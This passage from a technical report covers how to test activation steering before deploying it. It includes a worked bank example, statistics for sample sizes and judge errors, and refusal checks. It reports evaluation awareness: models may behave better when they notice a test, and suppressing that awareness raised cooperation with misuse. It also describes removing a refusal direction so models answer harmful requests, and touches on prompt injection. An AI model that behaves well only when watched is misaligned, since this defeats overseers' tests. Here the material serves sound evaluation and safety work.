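Only Shnaidman and colleagues ask for limits on who can use the technique. The other recommendations mostly help a deployer who already wants to behave responsibly. None of the statements defines a result that should stop a deployment, so a company could run a few tests, find a problem and still claim to have followed the advice.

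Morise's precaution fits the danger he describes, since an output filter might catch harmful text from a reversed safety vector. It would help much less against the misuses that Ye and colleagues list, because a harmful-content filter would find nothing to block in a polite refusal or a calm, well-written answer with the wrong date. To catch those, a deployer has to compare the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's.

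Guérand and Nguyen's statement is the most candid about measurement. They warn that a better score inside the activations does not guarantee safety in general, and their paper shows why. They present steering as a way to improve refusal, and their vector separated harmful from harmless requests slightly better than a simple average did. But the steered model refused harmful requests less often, and this change, which was the one that mattered to users, was not visible in the internal measure.

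### Developers that steer their own models as a test

Researchers have run steering experiments on commercial models as well as small open-weight ones. Anthropic has steered its own models before release to find out whether its other safety tests can be trusted. A model may recognise that it is being tested, a tendency called evaluation awareness. If it behaves well partly for that reason, good test results will overstate how well it behaves with real users. Researchers can look for this by steering the model away from evaluation awareness and running the test again. They don't intend to release the steered version.

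*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found that the model had become more aware of evaluations during the later stages of training. They took steering directions from sparse autoencoder components and from pairs of texts that presented a scenario as fictional or real, and used them to reduce how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test.

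Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, covers evaluation awareness in its alignment assessment. The blogger thezvi quotes the result of the steering test in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on the other evaluations. Steering also reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced awareness that the model did not put into words.

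Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than the ordinary tests suggest. Or considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would do the same with real users, and the ordinary test results would still be valid. thezvi comments that finding out which is right should not be very difficult.

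The vector might also overlap with directions for caution or refusal, and so make the model more compliant regardless of whether it detected a test. Steering with unrelated vectors of the same size would help separate this explanation from the others. If those vectors raised cooperation with misuse by the same amount, the result would be weak evidence about evaluation awareness.

Anthropic published the system card for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarizes the relevant part of the card, reports that steering against awareness of tests and monitoring again increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less often than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which is reassuring about Mythos Preview because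 the researchers had deliberately made conditions worse for it. The result is less reassuring about steering, since a vector aimed at something as apparently harmless as awareness of tests made a leading commercial model more willing to assist with harm.

These tests don't support steering a model that people are using. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes its white-box analyses in the section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. It also states that its evaluations describe the final model with its safeguards unless otherwise specified. Anthropic's plan to steer Claude Fable 5, by contrast, concerned real customers, though the company reversed it within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's earlier experiments on evaluation awareness could not have shown whether the vectors for that plan were safe. Those experiments used different vectors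 for a different purpose, and they measured effects in researchers' tests, not on customers' work.

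## Setting limits on the change and choosing a strength

A deployer who wants to steer a live service needs evidence about its own vector and its own users' questions, which no published experiment can supply. Before testing, it should write down what the steering is meant to change and how much other change is acceptable. It should then try to get the same behaviour with a prompt. Building a vector and looking for a suitable strength is worthwhile only if the prompt fails.

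### The written specification

Suppose a bank wants its customer assistant to give shorter answers. "Make the assistant concise" is too vague to test, because one reviewer might count words while another looks for unnecessary detail. The bank could define the target behaviour as an answer of 80 words or fewer. It should also set the smallest improvement that would justify steering, say, raising the share of answers within that limit from 22 per cent to at least 75 per cent. Without a minimum, a team that has spent weeks on a vector can call any improvement a success.

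The bank must also decide where the steering applies. It might want short answers in conversations about opening hours and card limits, but not in those about fraud or a death in the family, where a short reply could seem cold or leave out something important. The specification should list the languages the assistant serves and record the exact vector, layer, scaling rule and token positions.

The hardest part is deciding how much the model's other behaviour may change. The bank could set numerical limits before testing, since a promise of "no significant side effects" leaves people to argue about what counts as significant once they have the results. For example, it could allow false refusals to rise by at most two percentage points above the unsteered baseline, and the share of correct answers to fall by at most three. For rare failures, it may want to cap the relative increase as well,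 because a rise from 1 to 3 per cent stays within a two-point limit but triples the number of customers the assistant wrongly turns away. The limits should also hold separately for each language, since an average over all customers could hide a sharp rise in refusals among those who write in Spanish.

Some limits need to cover both increases and decreases. A fall in refusals may mean that the model has started to answer requests it should refuse, even though the fall looks like an improvement.

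Finally, the specification should name a person who can stop the launch, preferably someone who did not build the vector and has nothing to gain from its release. The bank should settle all of this before anyone sees a result, because a team that already likes the answers at the strongest setting will find reasons to accept a six-point rise in refusals. The bank can still change its mind later, but if the limits are in writing, the change will be visible.

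### Trying a prompt first

Most of this specification would apply equally well to a prompt. The best evidence that the bank should start with a prompt comes from SteerScope, a test suite that Yang and colleagues built to compare 23 methods. Of these, 19 steer activations, two use prompts and two fine-tune the model.

The researchers chose 500 concepts that a model could work into its answers and tested the methods on two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, as training material. A judge model then rated how clearly the tested model's answers expressed the concept, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clear). That rating is one of SteerScope's 15 metrics. Eleven more measure side effects:

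| Area | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Answering the request | Relevance to the question, fluency, and obedience to exact instructions |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Exam questions (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE) and easy mathematics problems (MATH) |
| Truthfulness and bias | Choosing true statements over common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), and social bias in two kinds of question (BBQ) |
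| Refusals | Harmful compliance and false refusals (JailbreakBench) |

The other three metrics measure how well the benefit carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets. Steering tended to lose more of the benefit in other languages than prompting did.

The researchers combined the eleven side effects by calculating how much each measure worsened under steering, as a fraction of its full scale, and taking an unweighted average. A combined degradation of 0.12 means that the measures worsened by an average of 12 per cent of their scales.

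A-PSR, one of the leading steering methods, reached that figure on the larger model while raising the concept rating by 1.30 points. On the smaller model, it raised the rating by 1.20 points with a combined degradation of 0.11. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) introduced the method in *Steer Like the LLM* and designed it to imitate prompting. They compared a model's activations with and without a prompt and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. A-PSR therefore adds a vector at every layer and adjusts its strength at each token based on that token's activation.

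No steering method beat the main prompting baseline without causing more side effects. For that baseline, a language model wrote a short instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's question. The next table shows results from a smaller test of the 9-billion-parameter model, with 50 concepts and English questions. All figures are changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2.

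| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than the tailored instruction did, but reduced relevance about five times as much. The difference-of-means vector did worse than the tailored instruction on every measure. The fixed instruction reduced relevance because it told the model to bring in the concept even if the answer then made no sense, so a deployer who tries only one poorly written prompt has not adequately tested prompting.

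The main result doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the side effects. They recalculated the combined degradation with a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8 per cent of cases on both models, no other method had both a stronger target effect and less degradation than the main prompting baseline. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, that share dropped to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger. Some steering method is therefore slightly more likely to suit a deployer better than prompting if the deployer cares about only one or two side effects.

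An earlier comparison of the same two models also favoured prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gave each method an overall score from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged 0.894, the best steering method 0.543 and difference-of-means vectors 0.239. Prompting improved from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the best steering method fell from 0.57 to 0.52. The ranking of steering methods is still disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders, which did badly in *AxBench*, can outperform simple baselines.

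Both test suites measure whether a model brings up a concept, which is different from making it brief or careful. How well steering compares with prompting seems to depend on the type of behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment as Bas and Novak's, reports that steering slightly outscored prompting on personality traits, by 90.8 to 87.9 out of 100. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A vector might therefore work as well as a prompt for making a bank's assistant warmer, but probably not for making it imitate a celebrity.

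Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering because an operator who accepts the extra side effects can increase a vector's strength until it produces the target behaviour more strongly than the prompt did.

Security is another possible reason to use steering instead of prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that prompts are open to prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document overrides the operator's instructions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that steering is more robust, since its trained vectors suppressed concepts even under prompt-based attacks that defeated defences written as prompts. But in *Steerable by Design* (2026), Castillo, Liu and colleagues found that hostile prompts defeated both prompting and activation steering on models comparable to their own. Their 3-billion-parameter model, trained with a separate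 control channel that ordinary text cannot alter, withstood those prompts.

Neither reason applies much to the bank. It wants a fixed length, not an adjustable one, and few people would attack a bank's assistant to get longer answers. The bank should write several prompts, test them against the specification, and stop if one passes. If none does, the work may still be useful, because A-PSR learns from answers a model gave when following a prompt.

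### What a single score can hide

AxBench's overall score, which SteerScope also reports, is the harmonic mean of three ratings from the judge model: concept expression (C), relevance to the question (R) and fluency (F), each 0, 1 or 2.

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. The harmonic mean therefore gives a low score to a model that repeats the concept endlessly and ignores the question, while an ordinary average would give it partial credit.

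The score distinguishes less well between other kinds of answer. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 also give 1.5, so a relevant answer that barely shows the target behaviour ties with one that shows it clearly but drifts off the subject. An average score of 1 over many answers could mean that every answer was mediocre, or that half were perfect and half useless. In the 50-concept test, A-PSR raised the score by 1.18 points and the tailored instruction raised it by 1.03, so a deployer who looked only at the score would have picked A-PSR without noticing the lost relevance.

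The score also ignores whether an answer is true. Suppose the bank steers its assistant to sound reassuring, and a customer asks whether there is a fee for using a card abroad. The assistant replies, "Please don't worry, you can use your card anywhere in the world free of charge." In fact, the bank charges 3 per cent. The answer is clearly reassuring, directly on the subject and perfectly fluent, so it can earn 2 for each rating:

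3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 2

This is the highest possible score. It follows from the judge's instructions, which are to rate relevance by topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness". SteerScope's exam questions partly cover what this rating leaves out, but they test general knowledge, mostly by comparing the probabilities of ready-made answers. The bank needs a separate test of whether the answers the assistant writes are correct.

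SteerScope's combined degradation has a similar weakness, because it is an average of eleven measures. If a vector made a model refuse every harmless request, when it previously refused none, and left the other ten measures unchanged, the combined degradation would be 1/11, or about 0.09, which is better than A-PSR's 0.12. Checking the other measures might not reveal the problem either. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on each side effect, the ranking for false refusals had little or no relation to most of the others, and sometimes ran the opposite way.

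Combined scores are reasonable for comparing 23 methods, but a deployer should measure the target effect separately from the side effects and set a limit for each side effect. *SteeringSafety* (2025), another benchmark, does the first of these by scoring unintended changes separately. It also divides the gain on the target by the room left for improvement, so a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts as half of what was possible, the same as a rise from 20 to 60 per cent.

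### Sweeping the strength

If no prompt meets the specification, the bank can build a vector and sweep its strength. In a sweep, the tester runs the same questions at several strengths and changes nothing else. One of the strengths must be zero, because the unsteered answers are the baseline for every limit. The others should range from one too weak to have a noticeable effect to one strong enough to ruin the text, so the bank can see where the damage begins. Yang and colleagues tried 14 strengths for most of their steering methods.

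The bank should then make a separate plot for each side effect, with the target effect on the horizontal axis, the side effect on the vertical axis, a point for each strength, and a horizontal line at the limit. The curve shows how much the side effect worsens as the target effect increases. The bank can also use these plots to compare vectors of different lengths fairly, because neither axis shows the raw value of α.

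Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain the usual shape of such curves in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They measured general performance by cross-entropy, a score for how badly a model predicts text. For a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, they proved that small strengths raise cross-entropy roughly in proportion to the square of the strength:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ cα²

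The constant c is never negative, and it is larger when the vector boosts some words much more than others. The damage depends on the square of α because training has already brought cross-entropy to its lowest point, where a small step in any direction raises it very little. As long as α stays small, doubling it roughly quadruples the damage.

In the theory, the probability of the target behaviour follows a different curve, an S shape that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then hardly at all. At extreme strengths, the model's output no longer depends on the user's question. Eleven real language models showed broadly the same patterns, though some drifted into punctuation instead of the target when steered strongly. In AxBench, stronger steering lowered relevance for every method, and in the earlier of the two layers tested on each model, concept expression rose with strength and then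 fell.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a strength in two steps. The operator first finds the strength at which the text clearly breaks down and discards everything above it. From the remaining strengths, the operator then picks the one that has the greatest target effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. The bank can follow the same rule but apply all of its limits instead of just one. The theory also predicts that the best strength varies from prompt to prompt, so the bank should run its sweep on the kinds of questions customers actually ask.

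Yang and colleagues found that some low steering strengths improved the other measures. On the smaller model, some vectors raised exam scores, and these gains vanished or became losses when the researchers reversed the vector. If any small disturbance helped, the reversed vector would have raised scores too, so it is more likely that the added concept overlaps with something the model uses to answer exam questions.

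This finding is compatible with the proof that steering raises cross-entropy. Cross-entropy averages over all kinds of text, so one exam score can rise while the average gets worse. Real models also have room to improve, unlike a model that had learned its data perfectly. The bank should still treat an unexpected improvement as a warning, because a vector for brevity that also raises exam scores is changing more than the length of the answers.

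### A worked example

The bank tests its best prompt and then three steering strengths. These figures are invented too.

| Setting | Answers of 80 words or fewer | False refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 22% | 3% | 92% |
| Best prompt | 61% | 3% | 92% |
| Strength 2 | 48% | 3% | 92% |
| Strength 4 | 79% | 4% | 91% |
| Strength 6 | 93% | 9% | 90% |
| Specification | At least 75% | At most 5% | At least 89% |

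The prompt does no harm but misses the 75 per cent minimum, so the bank has reason to consider steering. Strength 2 is also harmless but even less effective. Strength 6 gives by far the most short answers and stays within the limit for correct answers, but it raises false refusals by six percentage points, and the specification allows only two. Strength 4 is the only setting that meets every requirement, so the bank chooses it.

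A single score could have led the bank to the opposite choice. If the bank had subtracted the average side effect from the gain in short answers, strength 6 would have scored 71 − (6 + 2)/2 = 67 and strength 4 would have scored 57 − (1 + 1)/2 = 56. Strength 6 would have ranked first, even though at that strength the assistant turns away three times as many customers with reasonable questions as it does unsteered.

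The bank picked strength 4 because of its results on these questions, so those results may be partly luck. The bank should test strength 4 again on held-out prompts before relying on the figures. AxBench (Wu et al.) took the same precaution, using half of the instructions for each concept to choose a strength and the other half to score it. If strength 4 fails this test, the bank can try another setting, but it will need new questions to test it, because the held-out set will have influenced the choice.

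The product team may still prefer the answers at strength 6 and ask for a higher limit on false refusals. The person with the power to stop the launch should decide whether to allow this. If they agree, they should record the old limit, the new one and the reason for the change, so that a later reviewer can see that the bank raised the limit after seeing the results.

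## Choosing test prompts, sample sizes and judges

The bank chose a steering strength of 4 because false refusals rose only from 3 to 4 per cent. That result depends on which questions the bank asked, how many, and who decided what counted as a refusal. If it asked 50 well-written English questions about opening hours, it learned almost nothing about how often the model wrongly refuses customers who write in Spanish, report a fraud or send a tenth message in the same conversation.

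### What belongs in the test set

The best starting point is a random sample of real customer messages, with names and account details removed. Staff who invent test questions tend to write one clear question at a time, whereas customers misspell words, ask two things at once and paste in parts of bank statements.

A random sample will contain few of the messages where a mistake matters most. If one message in 200 concerns a death in the family, 600 random messages will include about three. The bank should collect more of these and report their results separately, because mixing them in would distort the averages for ordinary traffic. It also needs prompts for situations in which the vector might behave differently:

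| Part of the test set | Example for the bank | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | A misspelt message asking about card limits and fees abroad | The vector works only on tidy questions |
| Neighbouring tasks | A request for every document a mortgage application needs | The answer is short and leaves documents out |
| Out-of-scope topics | A question about card limits that turns into a report of theft | Steering stays on when it should switch off |
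| Other languages | The card question from a customer who writes in Spanish | The answer drifts off the subject |
| System prompts | The same question in the app and on the website | The effect disappears or becomes too strong |
| Long conversations | A dispute over a charge that takes 15 messages | Answers get steadily worse |
| Tool use | A transfer between two accounts | The assistant skips a required confirmation |

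Neighbouring tasks are easy to overlook because the target measure doesn't detect problems there. For example, a mortgage answer that leaves out half the documents can still meet the 80-word limit.

The bank should run every prompt with steering on and off, keeping everything else the same, and hold some prompts back for the final test.

### Other languages

The case for testing each language separately comes from SteerScope's measurements of how well steering carries over from English. Yang and colleagues chose a strength for each method using English questions and used the same strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For most methods, they tested 50 concepts, with 20 matching questions per concept in each language. They compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, because a model that already writes poor Korean would otherwise make steering look worse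 than it is.

The next table gives some of the results for the 2-billion-parameter model. Each cell shows the change in score from the unsteered model, first for English and then averaged over the other four languages. Scores range from 0 to 2. FLAS trains a separate network to produce the steering from a written description of the concept.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
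|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written for the concept | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 |

The difference-of-means vector expressed the concepts just as strongly in the other languages as in English, but its losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled. A deployer who checked only whether the vector still expressed the concepts in Spanish would have missed those losses. FLAS failed in the opposite way, losing more than half of its target effect.

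Most of the 13 methods that clearly helped in English kept their target effect, but 11 lost more relevance and nine lost more fluency. Four of the 13 were baselines, two using prompting and two using fine-tuning. Of the nine steering methods, seven lost more relevance and seven lost more fluency. The pattern was similar on the 9-billion-parameter model, where 14 of 15 methods lost more relevance and 10 lost more fluency. On that model, the difference-of-means vector kept 88 per cent of its English gain in the overall score, compared with 46 per cent on the smaller model.

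These averages don't show which of the four languages suffered most. All four are widely used, so results for a service in Welsh or Somali may differ. The test also used matching versions of the same questions, while real customers use dialect and switch languages mid-sentence. The bank should therefore collect messages from its Spanish-speaking customers instead of translating its English test set.

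### System prompts and question formats

Changing the surrounding text can also change a vector's effect. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of building vectors on eight behaviours. They used calibration questions to choose one strength for each method and model, then kept it fixed, as a deployer would. Every test was a multiple-choice question, and the main score was the average probability the model gave to the target answer.

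The researchers then changed the context by giving the model a role in a system prompt, adding a rule for it to follow, relabelling options A and B as 1 and 2, translating questions into Chinese, or encoding them in Base64, which turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. The table shows some of their results for difference-of-means vectors.

| Behaviour and model | Unsteered | Steered | With role | With rule | Relabelled | Base64 |
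|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Refusal, Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Refusal, Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Refusal, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The added rule lowered the refusal score of the steered Llama 2 7B model to slightly below that of the unsteered model without the rule. In the 13B model, the role raised the score by 0.11, so a system prompt can shift the score in the same direction as a steering vector. The role may also have made the unsteered model refuse more. The bank also needs to run the unsteered model under each of its system prompts to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the vector.

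The paper's leading example, hallucination in Llama 2 7B, is less dependable because all 15 of its results without stress are identical to those for corrigibility. One set is probably a copying error.

Ding and colleagues turned their measurements into three pass-or-fail gates. The first requires a target score of at least 0.70 that is at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's, a gain in accuracy, and consistent results across questions. The second allows average accuracy on four general tests to fall by no more than two percentage points. The third requires the steered score to keep at least 80 per cent of its value under the most damaging change of context.

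For refusal, all eight combinations of two methods and four models failed the first gate. The four that used difference-of-means vectors passed the second gate, and the four that used a trained classifier's direction failed it. Only one of the eight combinations passed the third gate.

These poor results depend heavily on the thresholds. The four Llama combinations scored 0.75 to 0.77 but failed, partly because the unsteered models already scored 0.65 and 0.67, so the gain was smaller than required.

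The third gate has a more serious problem, because a model that can't read Base64 has to guess, and guessing between two options gives a score of about 0.5. For refusal and hallucination, the scores of both methods under Base64 all lay between 0.46 and 0.51. A method that just cleared the first gate at 0.70 and then fell to 0.50 would keep only 71 per cent of its score and fail the third. The one combination that passed, a difference-of-means vector on Gemma 7B, did so because its steered score was already close to chance, at 0.58, so falling to 0.48 still left it with 83 per cent. The Base64 results therefore reflect what small models can read more than how fragile steering is.

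The test's design is more useful to a deployer than its verdicts. The bank should choose one steering strength and keep it fixed, test the steering vector with every system prompt the bank uses, and judge the vector by its worst result. It can leave out Base64 prompts because few customers write them.

### Long conversations and tool use

The evidence is thinnest for long conversations and for agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Yang and colleagues had their judge model score answers of at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, to single instructions. Ding and colleagues only asked models to pick an option, and Ye and colleagues used only single short questions. None of the three studies covered agents. A deployer who needs the model for either purpose will have to gather its own evidence.

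The steered model should write every answer in the conversation, while a person or another language model plays the customer. Replaying old transcripts is not enough, because the unsteered model wrote the earlier answers in them. The bank can compare the steered model's first, fifth and fifteenth answers to see whether quality declines.

To test tool use, the bank needs a copy of its systems with invented accounts. Testers should check whether the right amount reached the right account, because the assistant can write a fluent confirmation message even when the transfer went wrong. A steering vector for brevity might make the assistant omit a detail that the payment software requires, or skip asking the customer to confirm.

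### How many prompts to run

Suppose the bank asks 300 questions about lost cards and gets no dangerous answers. The true rate of dangerous answers may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and that chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If none of 300 test prompts produces a dangerous answer, the bank can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 1 per cent. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. A rate of 1 per cent would mean 1,000 dangerous answers a month in a service that handles 100,000 such questions a month. Bringing the limit down to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

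Detecting a change in a rate takes more prompts than most people expect. Suppose the bank wants to notice if false refusals rise from 2 to 5 per cent, and it tests the steered and unsteered models on separate sets of questions. The number of questions for each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.05, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009 ≈ 585. A slightly more exact version gives 588, so the bank needs about 590 prompts for the steered model and another 590 for the unsteered one.

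Many published tests are small by this standard. Ding and colleagues report refusal accuracies before any change of context that are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests a test of about 50 questions. With 50 questions, one changed answer moves the result by two percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, which near-copies are not. Suppose the bank takes 50 questions and writes each one in ten different ways. If the model refuses one version, it will probably refuse others. With a correlation of 0.3 between versions of the same question, the 500 prompts carry only as much information as

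500 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 135

independent ones. The same applies to conversations. Fifteen answers to one customer are closer to a single observation than to 15.

### Comparing the same prompt with and without steering

Running the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts makes the test more sensitive, because both then face the same hard questions. Suppose the unsteered model wrongly refuses 10 of 500 harmless prompts and the steered model refuses 25. If 7 of those refusals are on the same prompts, steering has added 18 refusals and removed 3.

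Only the 21 prompts with different outcomes bear on whether steering changed the refusal rate. If it had no effect, each would be equally likely to fall either way, like 21 tosses of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330) / 2²¹ ≈ 0.0015.

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting zero, one, two or three heads. This calculation is called the exact McNemar test. If the bank had treated the paired results as two separate samples of 500, the same totals would have given a p-value of about 0.01. Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. If outcomes changed in these proportions, about 365 prompts, each run on both models, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise.

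Some outcomes will change by chance alone, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Yang and colleagues removed this randomness to see how much a vector depends on its training examples. The bank should keep the settings it will use with customers, but it can run the unsteered model twice to see how many outcomes change without steering.

The refusal rate rose by three percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 4.8. The bank can be confident that refusals increased, but not that the increase exceeded its two-point limit, even if the p-value is small. The opposite mistake, treating a statistically insignificant change as "no effect", is more dangerous. A hurried team may make it after a test so small that even a harmful vector would produce no significant change.

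It is safer to approve a vector only if the upper end of the plausible range lies below the limit. Suppose the bank retests strength 4 on 500 held-out prompts and finds eight new refusals and three new answers. The rise is one point, as before, but the upper 95 per cent bound is about 2.1, so strength 4 narrowly fails the two-point limit. With the same proportions, about 600 prompts would bring the bound below two points. But results vary from test to test, so if the true rise is one point, the bank needs about 1,350 prompts for an 80 per cent chance of passing. It needs that many in each language, because its limits apply to each language separately.

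### Running many checks

If the bank checks eight side effects in five languages, it runs 40 tests. Even if steering changes nothing, each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If steering had no real effect, 40 tests at the 5 per cent threshold would still produce two false positives on average. The Bonferroni method, the simplest correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test would need a p-value below 0.00125.

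The refusal result above (p = 0.0015) would just miss that threshold, and dismissing it would be a mistake. The correction prevents false alarms but misses more real problems, which is often worse in a safety check. The bank can miss fewer by naming a few main checks in advance and correcting only for those. With five main checks, the threshold is 0.01, and the rise in refusals is clearly significant.

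A p-value below 0.05 on any of the other 35 checks can be a reason to repeat that check on new prompts. If steering changes nothing, on average fewer than two of the 35 will give a p-value that low on the first test, and any given check has a 1 in 400 chance of doing so on both tests.

For approval, the bank can use the ordinary 95 per cent bound for each limit, provided the vector must satisfy all of them. A vector that breaks a limit can be approved only if it passes that limit's test by chance, so the risk of approving it is at most 5 per cent, however many limits there are. The risk of rejecting a good vector does grow with the number of limits, which is another reason to run larger tests.

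### Errors made by the judge

The calculations so far assume that every answer is labelled correctly. A program can do this for some measures, such as the bank's target of 80 words or fewer, which needs only a word count. Deciding whether a vague answer amounts to a refusal takes judgement, and most researchers use a judge model for that.

Ye and colleagues checked their judge against independent labels for 400 steered answers. The annotators, who did not know which model or vector had produced each answer, agreed with the judge on 348 (87 per cent). Agreement was highest for mentioning ordinary things (92 per cent) and readable nonsense (90), lower for moods and styles (84), and lowest for refusal (82).

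The researchers considered this good enough for comparing sources of steering vectors, which seems fair when the gaps between sources are large, but it is too imprecise for a two-point limit. Rescoring with a different judge also raised the success rate of their strongest source in Llama from 39 to 86 per cent.

An agreement figure also leaves out what kind of errors the judge makes. If 3 per cent of answers are refusals, a judge that never reports a refusal agrees with the correct labels 97 per cent of the time. The bank needs two separate figures: sensitivity, the share of real refusals that the judge catches, and specificity, the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. With both, it can correct the observed rate:

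true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge labels 10 per cent of answers as refusals, with a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. These figures are invented for illustration. Then

(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625,

or about 6.3 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 62 are real refusals, and the judge catches 53 of them. It also wrongly flags about 47 of the other 938. Almost half of the reported refusals are mistakes, even though the judge is right about 94 per cent of all answers.

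The correction is only as accurate as the two figures it uses. If the bank estimates specificity from 200 answers that are not refusals, the true value could easily be between 92 and 98 per cent. The corrected refusal rate would then range from about 2.6 to 9.6 per cent. When failures are rare, the bank should therefore spend most of its checking effort on specificity.

Steering can also change how often the judge is wrong. A judge might mistake a very short answer for a refusal, and a vector for brevity produces many short answers. If the judge's specificity were 95 per cent for unsteered answers and 92 per cent for steered ones, the reported refusal rate would rise by almost three points even if the model refused no more often. The bank must measure the judge's errors separately on steered and unsteered answers, and use each set of errors to correct the corresponding refusal rate.

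### When people must do the scoring

The paired design reduces the amount of human checking needed. In the example with 500 prompts, a person could read both answers to each of the 21 prompts whose outcomes changed, 42 answers in all. That would catch most cases where the judge wrongly reported a change. They should also read a random sample of the remaining pairs to look for refusals the judge missed.

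The bank should have people score the answers directly for some work, such as tests in a language in which nobody has validated the judge. Yang and colleagues relied on a validation from AxBench, the earlier test suite, in which five people each scored 30 steered answers. That validation did not cover the Korean or Chinese answers in their own study, so some of the apparent loss of fluency could come from errors by the judge.

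People should also score answers where one mistake could do serious harm, such as advice to a customer who is being defrauded, and results so close to a limit that the judge's errors could decide the outcome. If the bank used the same judge to choose the steering strength, the final test also needs human scoring, because the chosen strength may have scored well due to the judge's mistakes.

Human raters also disagree with each other. In the AxBench check, different people's ratings had a correlation of only 0.57, about the same as the 0.58 between their ratings and the judge's. At least two people should score each important answer independently, using written definitions and examples, without knowing which answers came from the steered model. If they often disagree about what counts as a refusal, the bank needs to improve its definition before collecting more answers.

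## Checking refusals

The bank should check refusals early, because steering can easily make the assistant refuse more or less often. A vector for brevity could make it turn away more customers with reasonable questions, as it did in the bank's sweep, or help someone empty another person's account.

### Why one direction can control refusals

The best-known evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers built difference-of-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that controlled refusals best on separate prompts. Removing this direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless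 ones. For example, a steered Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga, replying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, suggest a simple picture of how steering affects refusals. Suppose a model refuses whenever the reading along its refusal direction, r, passes a threshold. Steering shifts that reading by α(r · v) for every request, as in the earlier toy example. With the threshold at 2, four requests might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

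| Request | Unsteered | Shift of +1 | Shift of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
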